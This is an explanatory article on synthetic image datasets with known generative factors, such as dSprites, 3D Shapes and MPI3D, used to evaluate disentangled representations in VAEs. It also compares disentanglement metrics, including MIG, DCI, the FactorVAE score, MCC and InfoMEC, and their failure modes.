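# Synthetic image datasets with controlled factors for testing disentanglement

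## What is a controlled-factor image dataset, and why was dSprites built?

A controlled-factor image dataset is a collection of pictures whose makers chose and recorded the value of every intended property, such as an object's shape, size, colour or horizontal position. Each property is a *generative factor*, one of the settings from which a program (in a few cases a camera rig) produces the image. Researchers use these datasets to examine models that learn, without labels, to compress images into short codes. Because the settings are recorded, an experimenter can check whether the code holds them in a recognisable form. For years the most common of these datasets has been dSprites, a set of small white shapes on black that a group at DeepMind, the London AI laboratory, published in 2017.

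A dSprites image of a heart is a grid of 64 × 64 pixels, stored as 4,096 zeros and ones. Five settings determine every pixel: the shape (heart), size, orientation, horizontal position and vertical position. A model that compresses the image also represents it with a short list of numbers, called *latent dimensions*, usually ten in the early experiments. In a disentangled code, moving the heart one step to the right changes only one of the ten numbers, and that number stays the same when the heart's size, orientation or vertical position changes.

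An entangled code can keep all the information about the factors. Suppose one latent dimension held the sum of the horizontal and vertical positions and another held the difference. A decoder could still place the heart exactly, and the two dimensions would be uncorrelated over the whole dataset, yet both would change whenever the heart moved sideways. *β-VAE* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2017), the paper that brought dSprites into use, makes the general point that older methods such as principal component analysis (PCA) also produce independent dimensions but do not ensure that those dimensions line up with the factors.

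Researchers agree on little beyond this intuition. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) note in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the field has no universally accepted formal definition. A result from the 2017 paper by Higgins and colleagues shows how interpretations differ. Their best model kept horizontal position, vertical position and size in one latent dimension each, but it spread orientation over two, which behaved roughly like the sine and cosine of the angle. Each of those two dimensions responds to a single factor, so the code counts as disentangled if that is the only requirement, but not if each factor must also sit in a single dimension.

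### The VAE and beta-VAE objectives

Most of the models that researchers have put through these datasets descend from the variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two neural networks. The encoder reads an image $x$ and outputs, for each latent dimension $i$, a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$. The model then adds noise, $z_i = \mu_i + \sigma_i \varepsilon_i$ with $\varepsilon_i$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the decoder rebuilds the image from the noisy code $z$. Training adjusts the weights of the encoder ($\phi$) and the decoder ($\theta$) to make this quantity as large as possible, on average over the dataset:

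$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z|x)}\left[\log p_\theta(x|z)\right] - \beta \, D_{KL}\left(q_\phi(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

With $\beta = 1$ this is the ordinary VAE. Higgins and colleagues made $\beta$ adjustable, normally setting it above 1, and called the result beta-VAE.

The expression in square brackets rewards faithful reconstruction. It is the logarithm of the probability that the decoder assigns to the true image, given the code, and it rises as the rebuilt pixels approach the real ones. Alone, it would favour codes with as little noise and as much detail as possible. The subtracted part is a penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the encoder's distribution for this one image, $q_\phi(z|x)$, departs from a fixed reference $p(z)$, which is a standard normal distribution in every dimension. For a single latent dimension it comes to

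$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right)$$

and this is zero when $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, that is, when the dimension emits the same noise for every image and carries no information about any of them. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5 costs about 0.8 nats (a nat is a unit of information, roughly 1.44 bits). Sharpening the same code to a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the cost to about 2.3 nats. At $\beta = 4$ the two charges become 3.3 and 9.2, so the sharper code pays off only if it improves the rebuilt picture by a good deal more. Higgins and colleagues arrived at the formula from that side: they asked for the best reconstruction subject to a ceiling on the divergence, and $\beta$ is the multiplier that enforces the ceiling.

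The formula does not refer to generative factors, but *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) offers a two-step explanation of why a tight ceiling should separate them. First, under a heavy penalty the noisy codes of different images overlap, so the decoder sometimes mistakes one image for another. These mistakes add the least reconstruction error when images with overlapping codes look alike, so the code comes to place similar images side by side. The axes could still sit at a slant to the factors, as in the sum-and-difference example. Second, the factors differ in how much they contribute to a good reconstruction, so the model does better by encoding some of them more precisely than others. The encoder can set precision only dimension by dimension, so factors encoded with different precision tend to end up in different dimensions.

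"Understanding disentangling in $\beta$-VAE" compared two models on pictures of a blurred dot that varied only in its horizontal and vertical position. An ordinary VAE spread the two factors over four latent dimensions, and a small change in the code sometimes made the dot jump. A beta-VAE with $\beta = 150$ used two dimensions. Another experiment fed the true dSprites factors to a simplified model through noisy channels, and raised the total capacity from 0.5 to 25 nats during training. At 3.1 nats the reconstructions showed only the sprite's position. Size had appeared by 7.3 nats, shape by 15.4 and orientation by 23.8. Position comes first because a sprite drawn a few pixels out of place has nearly all its pixels wrong, whereas a heart drawn as an oval has most of them right. On this account, the separation depends on how many pixels each factor changes, and so on the drawings as much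 as on the model.

The advice to keep $\beta$ above 1 has held up less well. In *L-VAE*, Mogultay Ozcan, Kalkan and Yarman-Vural (2025) trained beta-VAEs over a wide range of settings. Raising $\beta$ from 1 to 2 helped on dSprites, but lower values, including some below 1, did better on two later datasets, MPI3D and Isaac3D. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) reports its best beta-VAE on the 3D Shapes dataset at $\beta = 10^{-4}$. Some of the spread may come from how the reconstruction error is calculated. Averaging it over the pixels instead of summing it makes the same $\beta$ weigh thousands of times more, and Higgins and colleagues recommended scaling $\beta$ by the size of the image and of the latent code before comparing values.

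### Why photographs cannot supply the test

The 2017 paper by Higgins and colleagues begins with beta-VAE trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They inspected the model by *latent traversal*, in which they encoded one image, moved a single latent dimension up and down while holding the others fixed, and looked at the decoder's output. One dimension changed skin colour, another changed the picture's saturation, and a third turned an elderly man into a younger woman. They listed the third, as "age/gender", among the factors the model had discovered. Someone else might call it two factors in one dimension, a clear case of entanglement, and there is no way to check from the photographs because nobody has a list of the settings that produced them.

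*Disentangling Disentangled Representations* (2024) reports that CelebA has 202,599 images, each labeled with 40 attributes, but was not designed for disentanglement. The attributes describe features of a face and its accessories. They do not record the direction of the light or the exact angle of the head, so if a model uses a latent dimension for the light, there is no label to compare it with. The attributes are also correlated in the population, as beards are with being male, so a dimension that responds to one attribute will seem to respond to others. *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019), which introduced the MPI3D dataset, gives this kind of confounding as a reason why true factor values are often missing for real data, and adds that such data are expensive to collect. It gives CelebA only a qualitative role.

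Rendered images are also inadequate if only some of their factors are labelled. Higgins and colleagues also used a collection of rendered chairs in which the labelled factor was the viewing angle. Their model appeared to find the chair's width and leg style too, but without labels for these factors, they again had to judge by eye.

Researchers also can't rely on the training objective to judge disentanglement. In the 2017 experiments, good disentanglement often came with blurry reconstructions, and the sharpest reconstructions tended to come from entangled codes. A researcher who chose the model with the best reconstructions would therefore tend to choose an entangled one.

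Another difficulty would remain even with better labels, because the same property can be described in different ways. People may describe a colour by hue and saturation, while screens use amounts of red, green and blue. Matthey, Duan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* that these descriptions are equally valid, but a score computed from labels counts only the one used in the labels as correct. Controlled-factor datasets have this problem too, but their makers can keep the list of factors short and publish it, so that everyone at least works from the same list.

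### How dSprites is made

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues trained models on 737,280 images of hearts, ovals and squares in *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016), before the images were named dSprites. The 2017 paper used the same design for its numerical comparisons because the images have no confounding factors, only the five that generate them, so models can be compared objectively against the ground truth. Matthey, Higgins and colleagues released the dataset publicly as *dSprites* (2017), with documentation that specifies the details.

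Every picture shows one white sprite on a black ground, at 64 × 64 pixels, with no grey and no added noise. The shape is a square, an ellipse or a heart. Size takes 6 evenly spaced values from half to full scale, orientation takes 40 values around the circle, and the horizontal and vertical positions take 32 values each. The dataset holds every combination exactly once:

$$3 \times 6 \times 40 \times 32 \times 32 = 737{,}280$$

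The documentation lists colour as a sixth factor with the single value "white", so some papers describe dSprites as having six factors and others five.

A dataset that contains every combination of factor values exactly once is a *full grid*, and its factors are statistically independent. dSprites has 245,760 hearts, 40,960 of each size, and the same numbers of squares and ellipses. Knowing the shape of a randomly chosen sprite therefore doesn't help predict its size, as it almost always would with real objects.

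The order of storage makes the grid easy to use. Vertical position changes fastest from one image to the next, then horizontal position, then orientation, size and shape. Counting from zero, the heart (shape 2) with size 3, orientation 10, horizontal position 16 and vertical position 8 is image number

$$(((2 \times 6 + 3) \times 40 + 10) \times 32 + 16) \times 32 + 8 = 625{,}160$$

and the same heart one size larger lies 40,960 places further on. An experimenter can thus pull out any number of pairs that agree in one factor and differ in the rest, or the reverse, which is the raw material of most scores.

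Matthey and colleagues also chose the spacing of the values deliberately, taking the smallest steps that still gave a different picture each time. This follows the reasoning of the 2016 paper, which drew a comparison with infants, who see objects move and turn continuously. The paper argued that a model trained without labels cannot tell which pictures are neighbours if it sees only sparse snapshots. When the researchers tested this by thinning out the factor values, measured disentanglement fell as successive images grew less alike. Having fewer images was not the only cause, because a model trained on a subset of about 55% of the full size, with the fine steps intact, still disentangled the factors. dSprites therefore somewhat favours the beta-VAE, the method it was developed alongside, because the beta-VAE's designers expected both independent factors and small steps to help. These conditions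 are an *inductive bias* (an assumption that favours some solutions over others) in the data rather than in the model.

Matthey and colleagues describe the dataset as "a unit test of disentanglement properties of unsupervised models". In software engineering, a unit test checks that one component works on a simple input with a known answer. A method that cannot recover the position of a single white heart is unlikely to work on faces, but success shows only that the method works on that simple input. In the 2017 comparison, a simple classifier received differences between the codes of paired images and had to identify which factor the images shared. Each method's score was the classifier's accuracy. Beta-VAE reached 99.23% and the ordinary VAE 61.58%, but PCA, which can only take weighted sums of pixels, reached 84.9%. *Beta-VAE Reproducibility* (2021) concluded from the fairly high scores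 of PCA and the related method independent component analysis (ICA) that the dataset may be too easy, and went on to harder ones. PCA's score in the original table supports that concern, but ICA's does not, since it scored 42.03%, below the raw pixels at 45.75%.

### 3D Shapes and the other datasets

The best-known successor adds colour and depth. Burgess and Kim (2018), in *3D Shapes Dataset*, rendered a single object standing in a simple room and varied six factors: the hue of the floor, of the wall and of the object (10 values each), the size of the object (8), its shape (4) and the orientation (15 values between −30 and 30 degrees). Again each combination occurs once:

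$$10 \times 10 \times 10 \times 8 \times 4 \times 15 = 480{,}000$$

The images are in colour, at 64 × 64 pixels. Secondary descriptions can be unreliable. *DAReN* (2021) lists 16 orientations, which would give 512,000 images, but it also states a total of 480,000. The documentation gives the hue range as 0 to 1, but hue is circular, so 0 and 1 are the same red. *Spatial Broadcast Decoder* (2019) gives the range as 0 to 0.9, which yields ten distinct colours.

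The table compares these two datasets with the others that appear often in the literature. Most of its counts come from *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World*, and the Isaac3D counts come from *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders*.

| Dataset | What the images show | Generative factors (number of values) | Images and resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
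| SmallNORB | Real toys in front of a camera | Toy (50, in 5 categories), lighting (6), elevation (9), azimuth (18) | 48,600 at 96 × 96 |
| Cars3D | Renderings of car models | Car model, elevation, azimuth (24) | 17,568 at 64 × 64 |
| dSprites | White sprite on black | Shape (3), size (6), orientation (40), horizontal position (32), vertical position (32) | 737,280 at 64 × 64 |
| Color-dSprites | The same sprites in random colours | As dSprites; colour is random | 737,280 before colouring, at 64 × 64 |
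| Noisy-dSprites | White sprites on random noise | As dSprites; noise is random | 737,280 at 64 × 64 |
| Scream-dSprites | Sprites on patches of Munch's painting *The Scream* | As dSprites; patch and tint are random | 737,280 at 64 × 64 |
| 3D Shapes | One object in a room | Floor hue (10), wall hue (10), object hue (10), size (8), shape (4), orientation (15) | 480,000 at 64 × 64 |
| Isaac3D | Simulated robot arm holding an object | Object shape (3), arm horizontal (8), arm vertical (5), camera height (4), object size (4), light intensity (4), light direction (6), object colour (4), wall colour (4) | 737,280 |
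| MPI3D | Robot arm holding an object, in three versions | Object colour (6), object shape (6), object size (2), camera height (3), background colour (3), two arm joints (40 each) | 1,036,800 per version: simple rendering at 64 × 64, realistic rendering at 256 × 256, camera recording at 512 × 512 |

Different versions of a dataset can share a name. Some papers use a version of MPI3D with four colours and four shapes (460,800 images) and call it simply MPI3D. Falcor3D, a companion to Isaac3D, belongs to the same family. Researchers still use these datasets. *Disentanglement in Difference* (2025) uses dSprites and 3D Shapes because their factors are controlled and clearly defined. Mogultay Ozcan and colleagues used dSprites, Isaac3D, Falcor3D and a version of MPI3D. In *Unsupervised Decomposition and Recombination with Discriminator-Driven Diffusion Models* (2026), Wang, Anand and colleagues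 scored a diffusion model, a newer kind of image generator, on Falcor3D.

Nearly all of these datasets share three design choices with dSprites. One is the full grid, which includes every combination of factor values. This makes the factors independent, but each new factor multiplies the number of images. Adding ten colours to dSprites would increase it from 737,280 images to more than seven million, so makers who add a factor have to limit the number of values for the others. Isaac3D has nine factors and the same number of images as dSprites, but none of its factors has more than eight values, while dSprites has 40 orientations. If the 2016 argument about small steps is right, the larger steps between values should make Isaac3D harder for a beta-VAE, even without the added difficulty of its shading and robot.

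The grid requires discrete values because a finite dataset can only sample a continuous factor such as an angle. This means that orientation and shape are both treated as discrete factors, though they differ in kind. The 40 orientations have an order and neighbours, whereas square, ellipse and heart have neither, and it is less obvious what it would mean for one latent dimension to vary smoothly across the three shapes. The third choice, a single object per image, keeps the factors well defined. If an image contained two hearts, someone would have to decide which is which before "horizontal position" could refer to a single number.

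The random variants of dSprites relax a different condition, that the five factors determine every pixel. In the coloured, noisy and Scream versions, which Locatello and colleagues introduced, two images with identical factor values can differ in the tint of the sprite or in the whole background. A model can encode these differences, but no label describes them. In the Scream version, a patch of the painting in a random shade fills the canvas, and the sprite appears as a region of inverted colours, so the unlabelled background covers far more pixels than the sprite.

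Cars3D has the same problem, though unintentionally. Its labels cover the car model and the viewing angles but not the cars' colour, which also varies, and Matthey, Duan and colleagues state that the full process behind the images is unknown. A model that encodes car colour in a separate dimension meets the definition of disentanglement, but it can't be credited for this using the labels. The number of car models is also unclear. Published descriptions give 199, but the dataset has 17,568 images, which is not a multiple of 199. That total equals 183 × 24 × 4, which would fit 183 models seen from 24 directions at 4 elevations.

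SmallNORB departs furthest from the pattern, because its makers photographed 50 physical toys (animals, human figures, aeroplanes, trucks and cars) under 6 lighting conditions, from 9 elevations and 18 directions, which gives the 48,600 in the table. The MPI3D paper classes it as not "real-world", although the paper's text says that two cameras took the pictures. The dataset is a full grid in the sense that every toy appears under every condition. The settings for light and viewpoint are measured quantities, but the factor "toy" is a single label for objects that differ in outline, proportions and surface all at once.

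## How do known factors turn into a disentanglement score?

A disentanglement score compares the factor values that the dataset's makers recorded for each image with the latent code that a model computed for it. Before choosing a formula, a researcher has to decide what relation between the two counts as good. Dapueto, Noceti and Odone (2024), in *Transferring disentangled representations*, list three properties that people commonly want. *Modularity* means that each latent dimension encodes at most one factor. *Compactness* means that a single dimension, or as few as possible, encodes each factor. *Explicitness* means that the factor's value is easy to read out of the code, for example with a linear model.

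A code can have any of these properties without the others. The beta-VAE that stored orientation as something like a sine and a cosine was modular in that respect but not compact. The code that stores the sum and the difference of the two positions is neither modular nor compact, but it is fully explicit, because adding the two numbers and halving the result gives the horizontal position. A code would be compact but not modular if a single dimension stored 32 times the horizontal position plus the vertical position, each counted from 0 to 31, because both factors would occupy only that dimension.

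Much of the confusion over scores comes from using "disentanglement" for both modularity and compactness. The review *Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaidi, Boilard and Gagnon, 2020) groups the scores by whether they are computed by intervening on a factor, measuring information or training predictors.

### Intervention: the beta-VAE and FactorVAE scores

The score that Higgins and colleagues introduced with beta-VAE requires holding one factor fixed. In the version that Locatello and colleagues used, the experimenter picks a factor at random, such as object size, and draws two batches of 64 images in which that factor has the same value and all the others vary. The model encodes the images, and the experimenter pairs the encodings across the batches, takes the absolute difference in each latent dimension and averages over the 64 pairs. If one dimension encodes only size, its average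 difference is close to zero. The list of averages, labelled "size", is one training example. A linear classifier is trained on 10,000 such examples to predict the fixed factor, and the score is its accuracy on 5,000 new ones.

The classifier can succeed on an entangled code as long as the pattern of differences depends on which factor is fixed. For example, a code might store the two positions on axes tilted by 30 degrees. With the horizontal position fixed, one dimension changes by 0.5 times the change in vertical position and the other by 0.87 times. With the vertical position fixed, the two figures swap. A linear classifier separates these patterns easily, even though both dimensions mix both factors. *Enriching Disentanglement* (2023), which tests scores on artificial codes with known faults, reports a beta-VAE score of 0.96 for a rotated code. The classifier can also identify one missing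 factor by elimination. If the code holds every factor except size, then size must be the fixed factor whenever every dimension changes.

Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE score (2018) uses a simpler rule that prevents a factor the code ignores from being identified by elimination. The experimenter first measures the variance of every latent dimension over 10,000 random images and discards dimensions that hardly vary. The experimenter then takes a batch of 64 images with one factor fixed, divides each dimension's variance in the batch by its overall variance, and finds the dimension with the lowest ratio. A majority vote over 10,000 such batches links each dimension to the factor for which it most often had the lowest ratio. The score is how accurately these links predict the fixed factor in new batches. An ignored factor lowers the score because it has no dimension of its own to produce the lowest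 ratio.

Tilted codes can still pass. In the 30-degree example, one dimension always comes lowest when the horizontal position is fixed, and the other when the vertical position is fixed, so the vote is always right. But the rotated code in *Enriching Disentanglement* got only 0.34, about the same as a random code (0.33), so the result depends heavily on the rotation. *Measuring Disentanglement* confirmed, using codes built to be modular but not compact, that neither score falls when a factor is spread over several dimensions.

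The interventional robustness score (IRS), from Suter and colleagues (2019), measures how far the code moves when one factor stays fixed and another changes. It uses the largest such movement.

### Information: the mutual information gap

The mutual information gap (MIG), which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2018, requires no classifier and no matched images. It uses two quantities from information theory. The entropy $H(v_k)$ of a factor $v_k$ is the average number of bits needed to specify its value. The mutual information $I(z_j; v_k)$ is the number of those bits that someone learns by looking at latent dimension $z_j$ alone. For each of the $K$ factors, let $j_k$ be the dimension with the most information about it. Then

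$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{I(z_{j_k}; v_k) - \max_{j \neq j_k} I(z_j; v_k)}{H(v_k)}$$

Horizontal position in dSprites has 32 equally likely values, so its entropy is 5 bits. If one latent dimension carries 3.5 of those bits and the next best carries 0.5 (numbers invented for illustration), the gap for this factor is (3.5 − 0.5)/5 = 0.6. Rotating the code in the plane of these two dimensions until both carry the same amount, say 2 bits each, reduces the gap to 0. The code as a whole loses no information, because a rotation is reversible.

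MIG measures compactness. With a fine enough measurement, the dimension that packs both positions into one number would have a gap of 1 for each, since no other dimension contains information about either. MIG also doesn't distinguish between degrees of failure, so a factor spread evenly over two dimensions and one spread evenly over ten both get 0. *Measuring Disentanglement* notes this limitation for MIG and for the SAP score described below.

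MIG examines latent dimensions one at a time, so it misses another kind of duplication, which *Disentanglement Analysis with Partial Information Decomposition* (2021) studies. Two dimensions can hold a factor jointly even when neither reveals anything about it alone, just as two coin tosses can record a yes-or-no value by whether they match. If a third dimension holds the same factor completely, the gap for that factor is still 1, the highest possible score, even though the code stores the factor twice.

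The formula also leaves open how to measure $I(z_j; v_k)$ when $z_j$ is continuous. Locatello and colleagues divided each dimension into 20 bins and counted how many of 10,000 encoded images fell into each. Twenty bins can distinguish at most 20 values, or 4.3 bits, so the estimate cannot reach the full 5 bits of horizontal position even for a perfect code. They also calculated the factor's entropy with 20 bins, which reduces the mismatch. More bins raise this limit but leave fewer images in each. With 20 bins and 32 positions, 10,000 images give about 16 images for each of the 640 cells. With 100 images, most cells are empty, and $z_j$ and $v_k$ appear dependent by chance alone. *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues, 2023) describes estimates from binning as severely sensitive to how the bins are drawn. Published MIG values can also differ because Chen and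 colleagues scored the noisy code $z$, while Locatello and colleagues scored its mean $\mu$.

Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score (2018) uses the same table of mutual information but compares the factors within each dimension. It is highest when a dimension carries information about one factor and none about the rest.

### Prediction: DCI and SAP

Eastwood and Williams (2018) proposed separate scores for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, together called DCI. Computing them starts with training one predictor per factor, with the whole latent code as input. Locatello and colleagues used gradient-boosted trees, which are sequences of small decision trees where each tree corrects the errors of those before it. Each trained predictor gives an importance for every latent dimension. These values form a table $R$, where $R_{kj}$ is the importance of dimension $j$ for predicting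 factor $k$.

For disentanglement, the experimenter turns each dimension's importances into shares, $P_{kj} = R_{kj}/\sum_{k'} R_{k'j}$, and asks how concentrated the shares are:

$$D = \sum_j \rho_j \left(1 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} P_{kj} \log_K P_{kj}\right), \qquad \rho_j = \frac{\sum_k R_{kj}}{\sum_{k,j'} R_{kj'}}$$

The bracket is 1 when a dimension matters for a single factor and 0 when it matters equally for all of them. The weight $\rho_j$ keeps unimportant dimensions from affecting the result much. Completeness applies the same calculation to each factor instead. With $\tilde P_{kj} = R_{kj}/\sum_{j'} R_{kj'}$ and $d$ latent dimensions,

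$$C_k = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{d} \tilde P_{kj} \log_d \tilde P_{kj}$$

and the completeness score averages $C_k$ over the factors. Informativeness is how accurately the predictors recover the factors from the code. In the vocabulary used above, $D$ measures modularity, $C$ compactness and informativeness explicitness, although boosted trees can read far more complicated codes than a linear model can.

Values of $D$ from datasets with different numbers of factors are not directly comparable, because the logarithm's base changes with $K$. A dimension with 90% of its importance on one factor and 10% on another contributes 0.53 if the dataset has two factors and 0.80 if it has five.

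For the rotated code mentioned earlier, *Enriching Disentanglement* gives an informativeness of 1.00, disentanglement and completeness of 0.40 each, and a MIG of 0.17. This is the desired pattern, because the code contains all the information about the factors but separates them poorly.

DCI's main weakness is that its scores depend on the predictor. Hsu and colleagues object that tree importances come from counting splits, that the trees must be fitted to all the latent dimensions at once, which is slow, and that the result is highly sensitive to settings such as tree depth. They add that some earlier work did not tune these settings.

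The separated attribute predictability (SAP) score, from Kumar and colleagues (2018), also uses predictors but gives each one only a single latent dimension. For every factor, the experimenter finds the two dimensions that predict it best on their own and records the difference between their prediction scores. SAP is the average of these differences across all factors. Like MIG, it measures compactness and does not fall when one dimension encodes two factors.

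### The mean correlation coefficient

Theoretical work on identifiability, which asks when a model must recover the true factors, mostly uses the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). It assigns a different latent dimension to each factor, choosing the assignment $\pi$ that makes the average correlation as high as possible:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \max_{\pi} \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|\mathrm{corr}\left(v_k, z_{\pi(k)}\right)\right|$$

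The correlation is either Pearson's, which measures how well a straight line fits the relation, or Spearman's, which compares ranks and so also captures curves that steadily rise or fall. Both suit factors such as position and size. For shape, the result depends on the arbitrary numbers used to label square, ellipse and heart.

A code can score well above zero on MCC even when it mixes the factors thoroughly. In the sum-and-difference code, every dimension has a Pearson correlation of 0.71 with each position, so the MCC is 0.71. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, looked for further problems by building codes directly from known factors, without a learned model, so that any wrong score came from the metric. MCC stayed at 1.0 when they dropped all but one of the factors, because it averages only over the pairs it can match. It was about 0.85 when they stored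 each factor in two dimensions, as a sine and a cosine, and about 0.65 with ten dimensions per factor, although the factors remained fully recoverable.

A random code can score well when there are few images. Joshi and colleagues measured an MCC of 0.83 for a random code with half as many dimensions as images and as many factors as dimensions. The matching step picks out the largest chance correlations, which grow roughly as $\sqrt{2\log m/n}$ for $m$ dimensions and $n$ images. They consider MCC unreliable once $m/n$ reaches about 0.1. Ten latent dimensions and 10,000 images give a ratio of 0.001, far below that limit, but 64 dimensions and 500 labelled images give 0.128, which is above it. They propose scoring a random code as well and reporting the result beside the model's.

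DCI was unreliable for large codes in the same tests. Its disentanglement score for a linearly mixed code rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 dimensions per factor to about 0.80 with ten, though the code was no less thoroughly mixed. All the metrics still distinguished mixed codes from clean ones at two dimensions per factor, the ratio in the early dSprites experiments.

The scores place different demands on a dataset:

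| Score | What the experimenter needs | Property it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| beta-VAE, FactorVAE | Batches of images that share the value of one factor | Modularity |
| IRS | Images in which one factor stays fixed and another changes | Modularity |
| MIG, SAP | Factor values for a random sample | Compactness |
| Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity | Factor values for a random sample | Modularity |
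| DCI | Factor values for a random sample | A separate score for each property |
| MCC | Values of ordered factors for a random sample | A one-to-one match |

A full grid such as dSprites meets the requirements in every row. A researcher with an ordinary labelled collection can calculate the scores that need only a random sample, but may find few images that agree in exactly one factor.

### Agreement between scores on trained models

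Artificial codes show how scores can fail, but trained models might rarely produce such codes. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 14,000 models on eight datasets and calculated the rank correlation between scores, which is high when two scores put the models in a similar order. On dSprites and its coloured and *Scream* variants, all the scores except modularity and, to some extent, IRS correlated strongly. On the other datasets the correlations were mild. The most strongly correlated pairs were the beta-VAE score with the FactorVAE score, and MIG with DCI disentanglement. IRS did not correlate strongly with the beta-VAE and FactorVAE scores, which hold a factor fixed, although the two kinds of test should be equivalent when the factors are independent. Locatello and colleagues suspected that the way IRS is calculated caused this mismatch.

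Two metrics can rank individual models in opposite orders. Locatello and colleagues show two models trained on 3D Shapes whose latent traversals look about equally clean. Their MIG scores are 0.66 and 0.33, but their DCI disentanglement scores are 0.77 and 0.94.

Disagreement between metrics also affects the choice of settings. Locatello and colleagues picked the settings that scored best on one training run and compared the result with a randomly chosen model on another run. When they used the same metric and dataset for both steps, the chosen settings did at least as well as the random model in 81.9% of trials. When they used a different metric for the second step, the figure dropped to 62.1%.

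To find the cause, they split MIG, SAP, modularity and DCI into two stages. The first stage fills a table that relates factors to dimensions, using mutual information, tree importances or a simple linear classifier. The second condenses the table into one number. When all the scores were computed from the same table, MIG, SAP and DCI completeness agreed closely with each other and less well with DCI disentanglement. This is expected from their definitions, since the first three measure compactness and DCI disentanglement measures modularity. The strong agreement between MIG and DCI disentanglement in the first comparison therefore came partly from similar tables, and does not show that the two measure the same property.

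Changing the table while keeping the rule also changed the ranking of models, by an amount that depended on the dataset. The choice of table can also change which factors appear most entangled. For one of the best 3D Shapes models, the most entangled pair was object colour and size according to tree importances, but orientation and wall colour according to mutual information. Locatello and colleagues recommend the DCI rule with tree importances or mutual information, and ideally with both.

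Sample size also affected how consistently the scores ranked models. When a score was calculated twice, using 10,000 images each time, the two rankings were nearly the same. With 100 images, the rankings were much less stable, though those from the FactorVAE score and IRS changed least.

These results suggest why scores with different definitions often agree on VAEs. The trained models tended to have either one dimension per factor or a general mixture, and compactness and modularity are both high in the first case and both low in the second. The models seldom spread one factor over several dimensions that encoded nothing else. A new kind of model that did so could make the scores disagree.

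### InfoMEC

Hsu and colleagues built InfoMEC, short for modularity, explicitness and compactness, to remove several of these faults. It starts from normalised mutual information, $N_{kj} = I(z_j; v_k)/H(v_k)$, the share of factor $k$'s entropy that dimension $j$ accounts for. After discarding dimensions that barely vary, the experimenter calculates

$$\mathrm{InfoM} = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j}\frac{\max_k N_{kj}}{\sum_k N_{kj}} - \frac{1}{K}}{1 - \frac{1}{K}}, \qquad \mathrm{InfoC} = \frac{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\frac{\max_j N_{kj}}{\sum_j N_{kj}} - \frac{1}{d}}{1 - \frac{1}{d}}$$

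where $d$ now counts only the dimensions that remain. InfoM asks what share of a dimension's information concerns its main factor, and InfoC asks what share of the information about a factor sits in its main dimension. The subtractions stretch the scale so that it runs from 0 to 1.

Using a ratio instead of a gap lets every entry in the table affect the score. A factor spread evenly over two of ten active dimensions contributes (0.5 − 0.1)/0.9 = 0.44 to InfoC, while one spread evenly over all ten contributes 0. MIG gives both factors 0. For continuous codes, InfoMEC also replaces bins with an estimator based on the distances between neighbouring data points. For codes that take only a few discrete values, as in the model Hsu and colleagues proposed in the same paper, counting is enough.

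InfoE measures explicitness by fitting a linear model to the whole code and calculating how much better it predicts each factor than a constant guess does. On 3D Shapes, a plain autoencoder (a network that compresses and rebuilds images without the VAE's noise or penalty) scored 0.98 on InfoE, 0.41 on InfoM and 0.28 on InfoC. Its code would look nearly perfect on InfoE alone, because a linear model could recover nearly all the factors, but hardly any dimension encoded only one factor.

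If a code has more active dimensions than there are factors, some factor must use two dimensions or some dimension must mix factors, so InfoM (modularity) and InfoC (compactness) cannot both be 1. Hsu and colleagues prioritize modularity, and *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* does the same.

Across the models in their experiments, InfoMEC and DCI had rank correlations of 0.80 for modularity, 0.77 for explicitness and 0.59 for compactness. The agreement is good, but the two sets of metrics can still rank a pair of models in opposite orders, or one can tie models that the other separates. On Falcor3D, beta-VAE and the new model both scored 0.71 on InfoM, but they scored 0.32 and 0.50 respectively on DCI disentanglement. Recent papers often report both sets. For example, *Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations* (Velasquez Olivera, Thomas and Saad,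 2026) does so for four datasets.

InfoMEC still has two of the older metrics' limitations. InfoM and InfoC measure one dimension at a time, so they miss information that is present only in two dimensions together. They are also averages, and Gupta, Gao and Tolooshams (2026) show in *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology* that a high average can hide a failure on a single factor.

### OMES

Dapueto and colleagues designed OMES (Overlap Multiple Encoding Scores) for experiments on transferring codes from synthetic to real images. They wanted a result for each factor that did not depend on a trained classifier or an estimate of mutual information. They describe OMES as the first intervention-based score without a classifier, although IRS does not use one either.

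OMES uses pairs of images that differ in only one factor, the reverse of the pairing in the beta-VAE score. For factor $k$ and dimension $j$, the experimenter encodes the pairs that differ in $k$ and calculates the Pearson correlation $r_{kj}$ between the dimension's values for the first and second images. If the dimension does not vary with the factor, the two values in each pair are equal and the correlation is 1. If it encodes only that factor, the values are unrelated and the correlation is near 0. The association is $S_{jk} = 1 - |r_{kj}|$, so a high value means the dimension varies with the factor. For the sum-and-difference code, every association is about 0.5 because half of each dimension's variance comes from the position that stays fixed.

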